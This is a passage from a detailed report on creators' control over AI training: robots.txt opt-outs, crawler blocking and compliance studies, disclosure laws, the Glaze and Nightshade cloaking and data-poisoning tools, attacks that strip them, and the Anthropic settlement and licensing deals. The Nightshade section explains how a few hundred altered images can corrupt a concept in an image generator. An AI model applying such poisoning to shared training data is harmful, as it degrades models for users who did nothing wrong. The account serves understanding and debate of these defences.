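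Some developers have their own opt-out processes. In 2023 OpenAI let artists ask it to leave pictures out of future training, but they had to submit each picture separately with a description. In May 2024 it announced a more ambitious tool, Media Manager, to recognise copyrighted text, images, audio and video and let owners say whether OpenAI could train on them. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*, reported that OpenAI promised the tool by 2025 and that musicians and others immediately asked about the works it had already scraped. OpenAI missed the deadline. A former employee told TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority", according to *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025). In October 2026, OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* offered controls only for people who run websites, although Media Manager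 had been meant for everyone else.

### Blocking and licensing at the network

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between about a fifth of websites and their visitors. It checks each visitor's name, internet address and behaviour, and can refuse to send the page. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. Unlike robots.txt, the block does not rely on the crawler to read and follow an instruction, but it fails when a scraper passes for a person using a web browser. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers in this way, which Perplexity disputed.

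Network blocks also cannot separate uses that share a crawler, as Google's search and AI products do. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for attaching conditions to web access, Cloudflare says small sites must choose between allowing AI training and losing discoverability.

Really Simple Licensing, launched in September 2025 with the support of Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and other publishers, lets owners offer crawlers terms instead of refusing them access. A line in robots.txt points to a file that sets out the conditions, such as credit or a fee for each crawl. Crawlers can ignore that line, like any other in robots.txt, unless a network company blocks those without a licence. Collective licensing of web pages is only beginning. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reports that the Internet Licensing Collective,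 which pays publishers for content in AI search, signed up Yahoo as its first customer in November 2026.

### How many sites refuse, and whether crawlers comply

The best-known measurement of opt-outs is *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit by Longpre and colleagues of the websites behind several widely used training corpora. In April 2023, almost none of the text came from sites that restricted AI crawlers in robots.txt. A year later, restrictions covered more than 5 percent of the tokens, and more than a quarter of those from the most actively maintained sites.

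Later figures depend a lot on which sites researchers count. Among the sites IPTC monitors, 41.3 percent block Common Crawl and 38.5 percent block Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports that 13 percent of 668,523 websites had rules for AI crawlers in September 2026, but such rules can allow a crawler as well as block it. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the robots.txt files of 569 start-ups in October 2026 and found that only 18, or 3.2 percent, blocked any training crawler. The researchers sell a service that measures companies' visibility in AI answers, but the result is not surprising, since a software start-up's website is mostly advertising. They also cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do. If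 developers comply, these refusals make their training data worse as well as smaller.

There is less evidence about compliance. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested three versions of the file on websites its researchers controlled. AI search crawlers had a compliance rate of about 90 percent when the file asked them to wait 30 seconds between pages, 67 percent when it restricted them to certain pages, and 35 percent when it banned them from all pages. The first figure may overstate compliance, because a bot that visits rarely will wait 30 seconds anyway. The figures also cover only search crawlers that identified themselves, so they are weak evidence about training crawlers and no evidence about disguised ones.

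More recently, ScalePost, an AI visibility company, tracked crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on more than 50 publishers' sites and found that 0.15 percent of about a billion requests in 30 days were for robots.txt. That comes to about 1.5 million requests, or an average of up to 1,000 a day per site, which is plenty because a crawler needs to read the file only occasionally, not before every page. The figure does not measure whether the crawlers then followed the file's instructions.

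Hutiri and colleagues cite research that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large open dataset of captioned images. Most crawlers were not designed to check for such notices.

### The illustrator's fox, reposted

Suppose the fox illustrator puts a drawing on her portfolio site in 2019. LAION's software finds the link to the drawing and includes that link in LAION-5B. In 2024 she learns about robots.txt and uses it to block every AI crawler she can find, and all of them comply.

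A fan has copied the drawing to a forum that allows crawlers. A developer's crawler reads the forum's file, finds no objection and downloads the drawing. The illustrator's preference applied only to her website, so nobody has ignored a signal. She may never find the copy, because the fan left out her name. A preference sent by her server would also have been lost when the fan saved the picture. She could write it into the image file itself, but many sites strip such information from uploaded pictures.

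A developer may start from an old copy of LAION-5B that still links to a picture in an artist's online portfolio. Software that downloads pictures from a list of links may never check robots.txt, because it isn't crawling the site. A network block might stop the download. Neither robots.txt nor a network block affects copies that companies downloaded before 2024 and kept.

If an artist persuades a developer to delete every copy of her pictures from its corpus, the model already trained on them stays the same. Training on billions of other pictures adjusted the same weights, so no one can separate out and remove the effect of hers. The reliable method is to train the model again without her work, which is very expensive for a large model. Researchers have developed cheaper techniques, called machine unlearning, that adjust a model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on a work,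 but it is hard to show that none of the work's influence remains. Neither method changes newer models that developers trained on the old one's output, and Hutiri and colleagues note that nobody can trace whose work made that output possible.

Developers often replace their models, so an opt-out request made today can still affect the next one. This helps an illustrator with decades of work ahead more than one whose best-known pictures are already in training datasets.

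### Whether ignoring a signal is illegal

American law has no equivalent of the EU rule that commercial developers must respect a valid reservation of rights. In December 2025 Judge Stein dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had unlawfully bypassed an access control by ignoring robots.txt. He thought the file was more like a "keep off the grass" sign than a lock. A paywall or a network block is much closer to a lock, so using a disguised scraper to get past one carries a greater legal risk.

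A creator's refusal does not defeat fair use, because fair use exists for copying without permission. In Campbell v. Acuff-Rose (1994), the publisher had refused 2 Live Crew permission to use "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody, and the Supreme Court did not count the refusal against the group. Website terms that ban scraping may be enforceable as contracts against people who agreed to them, but crawlers usually read public pages without agreeing to any terms.

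Public promises may matter more. If a company announced that it honoured the shared signal but secretly ignored it, American regulators could treat that as a deceptive business practice. Competition law can also make a voluntary control mandatory. Under British rules introduced in 2026, Google must let publishers remove their content from its AI search features and must get their consent before fine-tuning models on it, according to The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results*. The rules apply only to Google because they are based on its power over search.

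### Opt-in or opt-out

Many creators think only opt-in counts as consent, because someone who has said nothing has not agreed. Copyright normally requires permission too. A film studio cannot adapt a novel just because the novelist never objected. Ed Newton-Rex, who organised the 2024 statement against unlicensed training, said of OpenAI's planned opt-out tool, Media Manager, that "most creators will never even hear about it" (PetaPixel, *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers*, 2025). He expected companies to use the tool to defend training on those creators' work.

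Developers reply that they cannot find and ask the owners of billions of works, most of whom would never answer. Search engines have long copied pages unless owners object, and an American court accepted this practice in 2006, when it ruled against Blake Field, a writer who had sued Google for storing copies of his pages. He lost partly because he knew a simple tag would have prevented the copying and chose not to use it.

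That case is a weak precedent for training on older work. Field knew about the tag, while an illustrator who posted drawings in 2019 had no tag to use and didn't know she needed one. The difficulty of finding owners is a better argument for opt-outs, but it doesn't apply to works whose owners are easy to find, such as a novel that names its publisher. Lawmakers could require permission for those works and allow opt-outs for the rest, although the fan's unsigned copy of the fox would then wrongly fall under the opt-out rule.

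The default matters because most people never change it. Of the 569 start-ups that Mehri and colleagues studied, 467 did not mention any AI crawler. An opt-out rule would let developers train on all of these companies' sites unless a general ban applied, and an opt-in rule would let them train on none, even though no one at the companies had made a decision. Keller and Thomson record such silence as "unknown" and take no position on what developers should do about it. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, objects that Kelley's design treats silence as permission.

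Hutiri and colleagues propose a finer-grained opt-in that would check consent at each request and assume refusal unless an artist had agreed. Software would pick out the artists and works a prompt mentions and look up their conditions in a registry. In their example, a user asks for "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. The software would refuse and suggest a change, because Grimes allows people to use her voice with their own songs but not with someone else's. Artists could set time limits, withdraw consent and see how often people had asked for them.

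This would help artists like Greg Rutkowski, whose names often appear in prompts. It would do much less for an illustrator whom nobody names, since a prompt for "a fox in loose ink" gives the software no name to look up. The researchers admit that well-known artists would gain most, and that it is unclear who should run the registry or whether the industry would join. Permission to train on artists' work would still be a separate question.

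### Disclosure

Creators can't enforce a refusal if they can't find out what a developer copied. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official form. Developers must name the large public datasets they used, describe their licensed and scraped data, and list the most heavily scraped websites, generally the top 10 percent by volume. Smaller companies can list fewer. A national newspaper will probably appear on such a list, but an illustrator with a small portfolio site almost certainly won't. The form does not cover individual works. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rule.

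A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet the Act's copyright duties. Signatories promise to follow robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable signals, to avoid piracy sites, and to give copyright owners a contact for complaints. Most of the largest American and European developers have signed, according to Alissa Cooper, but Meta refused.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires AI developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, whether any of it is under copyright and whether they bought or licensed it. The law covers systems released since 2022. Developers can meet much of this requirement with general phrases such as "publicly available web data", from which an illustrator could not learn whether her drawings were used. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it exposed trade secrets.

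Two bills introduced in Congress would make AI developers disclose training data, but neither has become law. The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, which Adam Schiff introduced in 2024, would have required developers to send the Copyright Office a notice of the copyrighted works in their training data at least 30 days before releasing a model, with penalties starting at $5,000. The TRAIN Act would let a copyright owner who suspects copying demand a developer's records through a court, and a developer that refused would be presumed to have copied the work. The TRAIN Act suits individual creators better, since they could ask about their own work without searching a list of billions.

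Developers say detailed lists of training data would help competitors and could run to billions of entries. Another reason for secrecy, which they mention less often, is that a list would be evidence against them. LAION and EleutherAI published their data, so artists and novelists could search it and use the results in court, while companies that disclosed nothing were harder to sue. Requiring all developers to disclose their data would remove that advantage.

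## Altering images to resist training

Artists who distrust opt-outs can alter their pictures instead. *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026) reports that scrapers targeted Cara, a social platform for artists, three times in August 2026 even though the site carried "NoAI" tags. Cloaking, which does not need a developer's cooperation, changes an image in ways people barely notice, so that a model learns the wrong thing from it. Because the change is in the pixels, it stays with the fox illustrator's drawing when a fan reposts the drawing on a forum, where her robots.txt file has no effect.

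The best-known tools, Glaze and Nightshade, come from Ben Zhao's laboratory at the University of Chicago. Karla Ortiz, one of the artists suing Stability AI, told Zhao in 2022 that she would like a tool that produced bananas whenever someone put her name in a prompt, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*. The laboratory released Glaze in March 2023 to protect individual artists' styles. Nightshade, released in January 2024, more aggressively aims to corrupt what a model learns about a subject such as dogs.

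### How Glaze works

Glaze mainly defends against fine-tuning. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that an imitator can adapt Stable Diffusion to an artist's style with as few as 20 of the artist's pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

Image generators convert each picture into a set of numbers that reflects its shapes, colours and brushwork. Small changes to the pixels can change these numbers a lot while the picture looks almost the same. Earlier cloaking tools did this to photographs of faces to confuse facial recognition. They worked badly on art because they used most of the change they could make without visibly altering the picture on features an imitator doesn't need, such as the position of objects.

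Glaze first picks a target style that differs clearly from the artist's own, perhaps Van Gogh's oil painting for the fox illustrator. A second model redraws her fox in that style and keeps the subject and layout. Glaze then looks for a small change to the original that brings its representation close to that of the redrawn version:

minimise over δ: Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δ| < p

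- x is the original picture.
- δ is the change to its pixels, called the cloak.
- T is the target style.
- Ω(x, T) is the picture redrawn in that style.
- Φ is the part of an image generator that converts a picture into its representation.
- Dist is the distance between two representations.
- |δ| is how different the cloaked picture looks from the original, according to a program that estimates what people notice.
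- p is the largest difference allowed.

Because the original and the redrawn version show the same fox in the same place, their representations differ mostly in style, so the cloak mostly changes style.

A person looking at the cloaked drawing sees a loose-ink fox, perhaps with faint marks on the white paper. A model fine-tuned on 20 such drawings learns to associate the artist's name with a style closer to Van Gogh's. When a user asks for a badger in her style, the model produces one in Van Gogh's style or an awkward mixture of the two styles. Even a partial shift can spoil the imitation, because few people want a pen drawing with thick oil brushstrokes.

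### How well Glaze did in its makers' tests

Shan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the work of 195 historical artists and four living artists who supplied private pictures. They then showed working artists samples of the imitations next to the originals and asked whether the protection had succeeded. More than 1,100 artists took part in the wider study. The table gives the share of ratings that were "successful" or "very successful", with p set at 0.05.

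| Pictures used for fine-tuning | Protection rated successful |
|---|---|
| Originals without a cloak | 4.6% |
| All cloaked | 93.3% |
| One quarter cloaked | 87.2% |
| All cloaked, with attempts to defeat the cloak | More than 85% |

Glaze also worked against a commercial service that imitates styles from uploaded pictures, although the researchers did not know which model it used.

The results are strong, but the raters heard about the study through artists' professional networks, including groups campaigning against unlicensed training, and may have wanted the tool to work. They also counted an imitation as a failure for ugliness alone. That is reasonable for an illustrator worried about lost commissions, but it makes the results depend partly on how skilfully the imitator fine-tunes the model.

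### Nightshade

Nightshade uses a similar method for a different purpose. For example, it might alter a picture of a dog, captioned "dog", so that a model represents it like a picture of a cat. A model trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs.

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found that between 50 and 200 altered pictures were enough to corrupt a concept in a model. They trained one model from scratch on a million images and continued training existing models with 100,000 more. Researchers had thought that poisoning a model, which means corrupting it through its training data, required altering close to 20 percent of the data. *Nightshade* points out that only a few thousand of the billions of pictures in a training corpus may relate to any one concept. The damage also spread to related concepts, so poisoning "dog" affected "puppy"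 as well.

The test corpora were far smaller than commercial ones. Two hundred pictures are 0.02 percent of a million, and the same share of LAION-5B's English-language pictures would be about 460,000. The number needed to poison a subject may not grow in proportion to the corpus, but a common subject such as dogs is probably much harder to poison in a full-sized corpus than in the tests. A rare subject would be easier to poison. Developers seldom explain why a model draws something badly, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether Nightshade had ever damaged a commercial generator.

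Nightshade does not protect an artist's style. On the Nightshade website, the team advised artists who fear imitation not to post pictures treated with Nightshade alone, and to apply Nightshade before Glaze if they wanted both. It warned that using the two together might leave more visible marks.

### Removing the protection

The most direct challenge to Glaze came from Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and compared its imitations with those from a model trained on unprotected pictures. Five online workers judged each pair. Workers would prefer the imitation from protected pictures about half the time if the protection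 did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

Glaze lost some of its effect even before anyone tried to remove the cloaking, apparently because Hönig and colleagues used a slightly different fine-tuning program from the one in Glaze's own tests. Workers preferred the imitation trained on cloaked pictures to one trained on unaltered pictures in 30 percent of comparisons. When the researchers first processed the cloaked pictures with ordinary image software, some of which predated Glaze, the median artist's figure rose above 40 percent for all three tools. The workers were not artists, and most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. The workers' judgments may still be relevant, because an illustrator's clients are usually not artists either.

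The Glaze team confirmed that the method significantly affected version 1 of the tool and had some effect on version 2.0, and released version 2.1 to resist it. The team also argued that removing a cloak discards some of the detail an imitator wants, especially in heavily textured art. Flat, smooth pictures lose less, so they are easier to imitate after cleaning. More generally, the team argues on the Glaze website that imperfect protection is still worth having, as with antivirus software and spam filters.

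The comparison with spam filters only partly works, because an illustrator cannot update a drawing that somebody has already downloaded. Imitators can keep old cloaked pictures until a better removal method appears. Hönig and colleagues also worry that artists who trust the tools will post work they would otherwise have kept private. Whether the tools harm those artists depends on what they would have done without Glaze. If they had to post their work to find clients, they are better off with a weak cloak than with none.

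*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) attacked both tools in a different way. Anyone can use Glaze and Nightshade, so the researchers could alter pictures themselves and train a program to recognise the changes. The program identified 99.98 percent of Nightshade pictures without flagging any ordinary ones, then removed the changes so that the pictures were fit for training again. It also worked against Glaze. The researchers described LightShed as a call for better tools, and they share the code only on request, for research.

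Detection would help artists if developers used it to discard altered pictures, because most of these artists want their work excluded from training. A developer that instead removed the alterations and trained on the pictures would find it hard to claim that it had not known the artists objected.

### Results from 2026

Research in 2026 has mostly found the same weaknesses. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image models removed the protection of six schemes, and did so better than software designed for the purpose. Image models may therefore get better at removing cloaks as they improve, even if nobody develops them for that use.

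Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected*, tested six cloaking methods, not including Glaze, on 300 artworks. They fine-tuned a model on one picture at a time, which is now enough to imitate a style. The same method at the same strength protected some pictures well and others hardly at all. They set a pass mark at roughly the point where half the imitations had lost the style or were too distorted to use. By one measure of style, the usual practice of treating every picture alike left 18 percent of all the artworks below that mark, and 48 percent of the quarter that were hardest to protect.

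Kang and colleagues' program predicts how well a picture will be protected and chooses the weakest treatment that should be enough. At the same average visibility, it cut the two failure rates to about 4 and 3 percent. It also warns artists when no treatment is likely to work, which partly addresses the complaint about false confidence. However, when the imitator tried hard to clean the pictures, few stayed protected, whichever treatment the artist used.

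These tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL, which are now old models. They provide little evidence about the newest commercial generators, some of which can imitate a style without any fine-tuning by the user. In March 2025, for example, ChatGPT users posted large numbers of pictures online in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. The Glaze team says that its tool gives little or no protection to styles that a model has already learned.

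Some researchers now want to build the protection into the model. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) describes models altered so that they cannot edit protected pictures faithfully or learn to reproduce particular subjects. This could be more reliable than cloaking, but artists would again depend on developers to cooperate, and people could keep using copies of older models.

### What cloaking costs an artist

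Artists downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times in roughly its first three months, and Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. By mid-2025 the two tools together had almost nine million downloads, according to the University of Cambridge. These figures probably overstate the number of users, since artists may download each new version. But the counts may also leave out people who use WebGlaze, the team's free online service.

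In the original tests, Glaze took an average of 1.2 minutes per picture on a powerful graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. At those speeds, the fox illustrator would need about 10 hours to cloak her 500 drawings with the card and about 61 hours without it. Nightshade, at 94 seconds a picture, would add another 13 hours. WebGlaze works without a good computer, but it is open by invitation only, to artists who don't use generative AI.

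The changes are most visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, as in a drawing of a fox on plain white paper. More than 92 percent of the artists in Glaze's study were willing to post pictures cloaked at the standard strength, and about a third would have accepted obvious changes four times as large. Many already posted small or watermarked copies, so they were used to making their pictures look slightly worse.

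Neither tool can alter pictures that developers have already collected. LAION released LAION-5B a year before Glaze came out, and an imitator can still fine-tune a model on an illustrator's old drawings. New work gradually dilutes the old. More than 40 percent of the artists with work online expected that what they added within a year would make up at least a fifth of their total. A beginner whose style is still changing therefore gains much more from Glaze than a well-known painter.

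### Poisoning as protest

Nightshade needs a stronger justification than style cloaking because it can affect anyone who uses a model trained on the altered images, whereas cloaking mostly affects people who set out to imitate the artist.

The Nightshade team argues that opt-outs are weak and, according to MediaNama (2024), says it aims to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures, not to break models. If developers had to check every scraped picture for poison, they might prefer to pay for clean ones. On this view, poisoning can be useful even if developers can remove it, as long as removing it costs money. Zhao compared the tool to "putting hot sauce in your lunch" to stop a colleague stealing it from the office fridge, according to The Week's *Nightshade*, and told the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains that it gives copyright "a little bit of teeth".

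Critics have called altering images to resist training something close to illegal hacking, according to Breen's *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models*. That seems unfair to an illustrator who alters her own drawings and posts them on her own site, since she doesn't break into any system or harm a developer that leaves her work alone. It would be much harder to defend someone who slipped altered pictures into a shared research dataset to ruin it.

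The stronger objection is that a poisoned model gives wrong pictures to people who never scraped anything. Nightshade also affects a European university that has a legal right to copy pictures for research in the same way as a company that ignores opt-outs. Shawn Shan, who led the work on both tools, accepted in an interview with The Markup (2023) that there might be "some collateral damage" but thought it worthwhile because artists have so little power. The harm to any one user is probably small, since a person who asks for a dog and gets a cat can use another generator.

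LightShed weakens the economic argument for Nightshade more than the moral one. If one program can find nearly every Nightshade picture, a large company can add it to the filters it already runs, possibly for far less than licences would cost. A volunteer group with little money may not manage this, so Nightshade could most deter the developers who are most open about their data. Nightshade could still work if its makers changed it often enough to stay ahead of detectors, but they would need continued research grants.

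The idea has also spread to writing. In July 2026, type designers released ShieldFont, a free typeface meant to pollute AI training on scraped text (Foley, 2026, *This free font "poisons" AI*). Like the fan-fiction writers who contaminate their own stories, its users can register an objection even if no model gets worse.

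## Paying creators: settlements, licences and levies

Many creators who use opt-outs and cloaking would accept training if someone asked first and paid them. The largest payment so far came from a lawsuit over piracy. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from two shadow libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when William Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement of an American copyright case.

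### Who qualified

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, but the settlement covers only 482,460 books. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), a book needed an ISBN or ASIN, the numbers that publishers and Amazon use to identify books. Its owner also needed to have registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

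Duplicate files explain part of the gap between seven million and 482,460, but the registration rule also excluded many authors. Most countries have no such register, so foreign writers often have no reason to register in the United States. Several Italian publishers asked the court to widen the definition. Martínez-Olguín refused, noting that owners of books left off the official list keep the right to sue.

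### Why Anthropic settled

Charles Graeber, one of the three writers who sued, had two books in the case. On his own he could have won at most $300,000, which would not have paid for a long lawsuit against a large company. In July 2025 Alsup certified the case as a class action covering every qualifying owner.

The statutory damages that a court can award without proof of loss run from $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. With a class of this size, the sums were:

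- Lowest usual award: 482,460 × $750 = about $362 million
- Highest award: 482,460 × $150,000 = about $72.4 billion
- Settlement: $1.5 billion ÷ 482,460 = about $3,109 a book

Anthropic paid about four times the usual minimum and 2 percent of the maximum. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* calls the case "bet-the-company" litigation, in which a defendant with good arguments may still settle because a loss could cost more than the company is worth.

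The authors also faced risks. Anthropic had asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the class certification, and without a class most of the copyright owners would have had no practical way to sue. Courts have also questioned whether huge statutory awards to large classes are constitutional, so an appeals court might have reduced a multi-billion-dollar verdict.

### What the settlement does not permit

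Owners gave up their claims about Anthropic's copying of the listed books before 25 August 2025, but the settlement isn't a licence, and they can still sue over Claude's outputs and later conduct. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) contrasts this with Google's proposed book-scanning settlement, which a judge rejected in 2011 partly because it would have released future claims.

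Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, but it does not have to delete or retrain Claude. It says no part of either collection was in the training corpus of any model it has released commercially. If so, the settlement pays for the copying of pirated books into a library, not for training Claude, although many authors and news reports describe it as payment for training. Anthropic can keep the books it bought and scanned, and Alsup's ruling that training on them was fair use still stands.

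This makes $3,100 a poor guide to what training on a novel is worth. It reflects how much Anthropic feared a trial.

### What authors receive

The authors' lawyers first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded about $101.6 million, or about $2,953 an hour according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). Owners claimed 440,490 of the books, or 91.3 percent, and they share the money for the unclaimed books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation that each claimed book will bring in about $3,127 after the lawyers' fees and other costs. The unclaimed shares have therefore roughly made up for the deductions.

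Most authors will get half of that, about $1,560, and their publishers will get the rest. According to Publishers Weekly (2025), Alsup had insisted that the class include everyone who owned the relevant copyright. Authors who have taken back the rights to their books keep the whole amount. If three academics wrote a book for a university press that still holds the rights, the press gets half and each academic gets a sixth. Owners can ask for a different split if their contract provides for one, and a court-appointed official settles disputes.

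According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, about 70 percent of each award, would go out in the week of 23 November 2026. That instalment should be about $2,204 a book, according to a report by the class's lawyers quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026). The rest will follow Anthropic's final payment, due in 2027. Payments will be delayed for books whose owners disagree about how to split the award. By early September there were three appeals, two of them from law firms seeking a share of the fees.

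Reactions to the settlement were mixed. Graeber told Veltman he was proud that a group of authors had held together against a company like Anthropic, but he had turned down so much work during the case that "I'm much poorer for this settlement, ironically." Andrea Bartz, another plaintiff, still rejects the idea that training is fair use when the resulting products compete with authors. The Authors Guild stressed that large-scale piracy now carries a high price.

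Much of the anger concerns publishers. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles in the settlement, which should bring it about $21 million. One author told Writer Beware's Victoria Strauss on social media that a publisher had failed to register three of the author's books, so the author would get nothing for them, and would still take half the money for two others. Another reader of the blog thought many authors would never have heard of the settlement without the publishers' help, and said a relative who writes scholarly books was pleased with both the money and Claude's use of the work.

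Owners of only 1,802 books opted out of the settlement. About 100 authors and publishers who did so, including the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, have sued Anthropic separately. They gave up a guaranteed $3,100 a book for the chance to win up to $150,000 a book.

### Deals with publishers, news groups and image libraries

Wolters Kluwer expects some developers to buy licences they may not need, to avoid a similar lawsuit. Several ways to pay creators already exist or have been proposed.

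| Route | Who pays | Who gets the money first | Who sets creators' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct deal | One developer | A publisher, newspaper or image library | That company, under its contracts with creators |
| Sale of users' posts | One developer | The platform | The platform, which usually pays users nothing |
| Collective licence | Any developer that buys one | A society acting for rights holders | The society, under its members' rules |
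| Compulsory licence or levy | Every company the law covers | A body named by law | Legislators or officials |

OpenAI signed its first large news agreement with the Associated Press in July 2023. Its 2024 deal with News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Times* of London, is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. These sums usually cover the right to display new articles in a chatbot as well as the right to train on old ones.

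Reporters have no automatic claim to this money, because their employers normally own what they write. Staff unions at The Atlantic and Vox Media complained in 2024 that they had learned of their companies' agreements with OpenAI only when the public did. In France, however, a law entitles journalists to a share of what technology companies pay to use news, and *Le Monde* passes on a quarter of its income from AI deals.

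In November 2024 HarperCollins asked some non-fiction authors to license older titles to a technology company, reportedly Microsoft, for three years. The fee was $5,000 a book, split equally between author and publisher. Authors could refuse, and the licence limited how much of a book the model could reproduce, reportedly to 200 consecutive words or 5 percent of the text. Daniel Kibblesmith, a comedy writer, published online the offer he had received for a children's book and called it abominable. The Authors Guild welcomed the fact that authors had a choice but thought half the fee was far too much for the publisher.

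Academics often had no choice about licensing their work. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced an agreement with Microsoft in May 2024 with an initial payment of $10 million. Many Taylor & Francis authors learned about it from the news and could not withdraw their work, because they had signed over their copyright to get published. Novelists with agents usually keep more rights, so they can more easily insist on being asked.

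Image libraries have sold bulk access to their archives. Shutterstock reportedly signed agreements with Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple worth between $25 million and $50 million each, and it shares some of its AI income with photographers and illustrators through a fund. Freepik's chief executive said in 2024 that two large technology companies were paying 2 to 4 cents a picture for most of its archive of 200 million. At 4 cents, the fox illustrator's 500 drawings would earn $20 before the library took its share. That is trivial compared with the loss of one commission, though it might be a fair price for what 500 pictures add to a very large corpus.

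### Platforms that sell users' posts

Reddit, a discussion forum site, told investors in February 2024 that it had signed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million, lasting two to three years. Google reportedly pays it about $60 million a year. The people who wrote the posts receive none of this money. They still own the copyright, but they gave Reddit broad permission to reuse their posts when they accepted its terms.

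Stack Overflow caused more anger when it announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024. The Creative Commons licence on its answers requires credit and requires anyone who adapts an answer to share the result on the same terms. Some contributors tried to delete their best answers. The site does not let people delete an answer that the questioner has accepted, so they replaced the text with protest messages. Moderators restored the originals and suspended some of the protesters. Ben Humphreys, a game developer who was suspended for a week, published the message in which moderators told him that posts were part of a shared effort and useful to others even if their authors changed their minds.

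Stack Overflow's defenders can say that the company has paid to run a free site for years and needs new income as fewer people visit. OpenAI also undertook to credit the site in ChatGPT's answers, but the licence promised credit to the person who wrote each answer. Many contributors had given their work to other programmers and were not asking for money. They objected to a company selling access to work it had not written.

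### Collective licences in Britain and the Nordic countries

Individual creators rarely get direct deals, because negotiating with each of them costs more than their work is worth to a developer. Collective licences are meant to solve this by having a society negotiate for all its members at once and divide the income. Such societies have paid songwriters for radio broadcasts for about a century.

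In Britain the Copyright Licensing Agency sells licences that let schools, universities and companies photocopy or scan extracts from books and magazines. In April 2025 the agency, together with ALCS, which represents authors, and a sister body for publishers, announced plans for a licence covering generative AI training. It is meant for rights holders who are too small to negotiate for themselves. In an ALCS survey, most members said they would welcome a collective licence. Developers, however, have little reason to buy one if they can lawfully train abroad for free.

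The Nordic countries have gone further with extended collective licensing. Once a collecting society represents a substantial number of the creators in a field, the law can extend its licences to creators who never joined. These creators can claim payment and can usually withdraw their work. A developer therefore gets permission for nearly everything in a field without finding every owner. But creators who have never heard of the licence are included by default, as under an opt-out.

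In late 2024 Spain's culture ministry proposed extended collective licences for training general-purpose AI models. It withdrew the plan in January 2025 after Spanish creators protested. They worried that a collecting society they had not chosen would license their work at a price they had not agreed to.

In September 2025 Stim, the society that collects royalties for Sweden's songwriters, launched a voluntary licence for companies that train music generators. Developers pay fees and a share of their revenue, and must use software that tries to trace generated songs back to the music behind them. Stim can offer this licence because it already has records of who wrote which songs, and only a few companies need the licence. No society has comparable records for the drawings on the open web.

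### Compulsory licences and levies

A compulsory licence replaces the owner's right to refuse with a right to be paid. The best-known example came from player pianos, which played songs from perforated paper rolls. In 1908 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a roll was not a copy of the sheet music because people could not read it, so composers were owed nothing. The next year, Congress let anyone record a song that had already been released on a roll or disc, at a fixed price of two cents a copy. The argument about whether a model's weights contain copies of songs is similar.

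In December 2025 a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade recommended giving AI developers automatic permission to train on any work they could lawfully access, with no right for owners to refuse. Developers would pay a percentage of their revenue once they began selling a product, including for models already trained. Officials would set the rate, and one central body would collect the money and distribute it through societies for each kind of work. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, instead wanted a copyright exception that let owners opt out.

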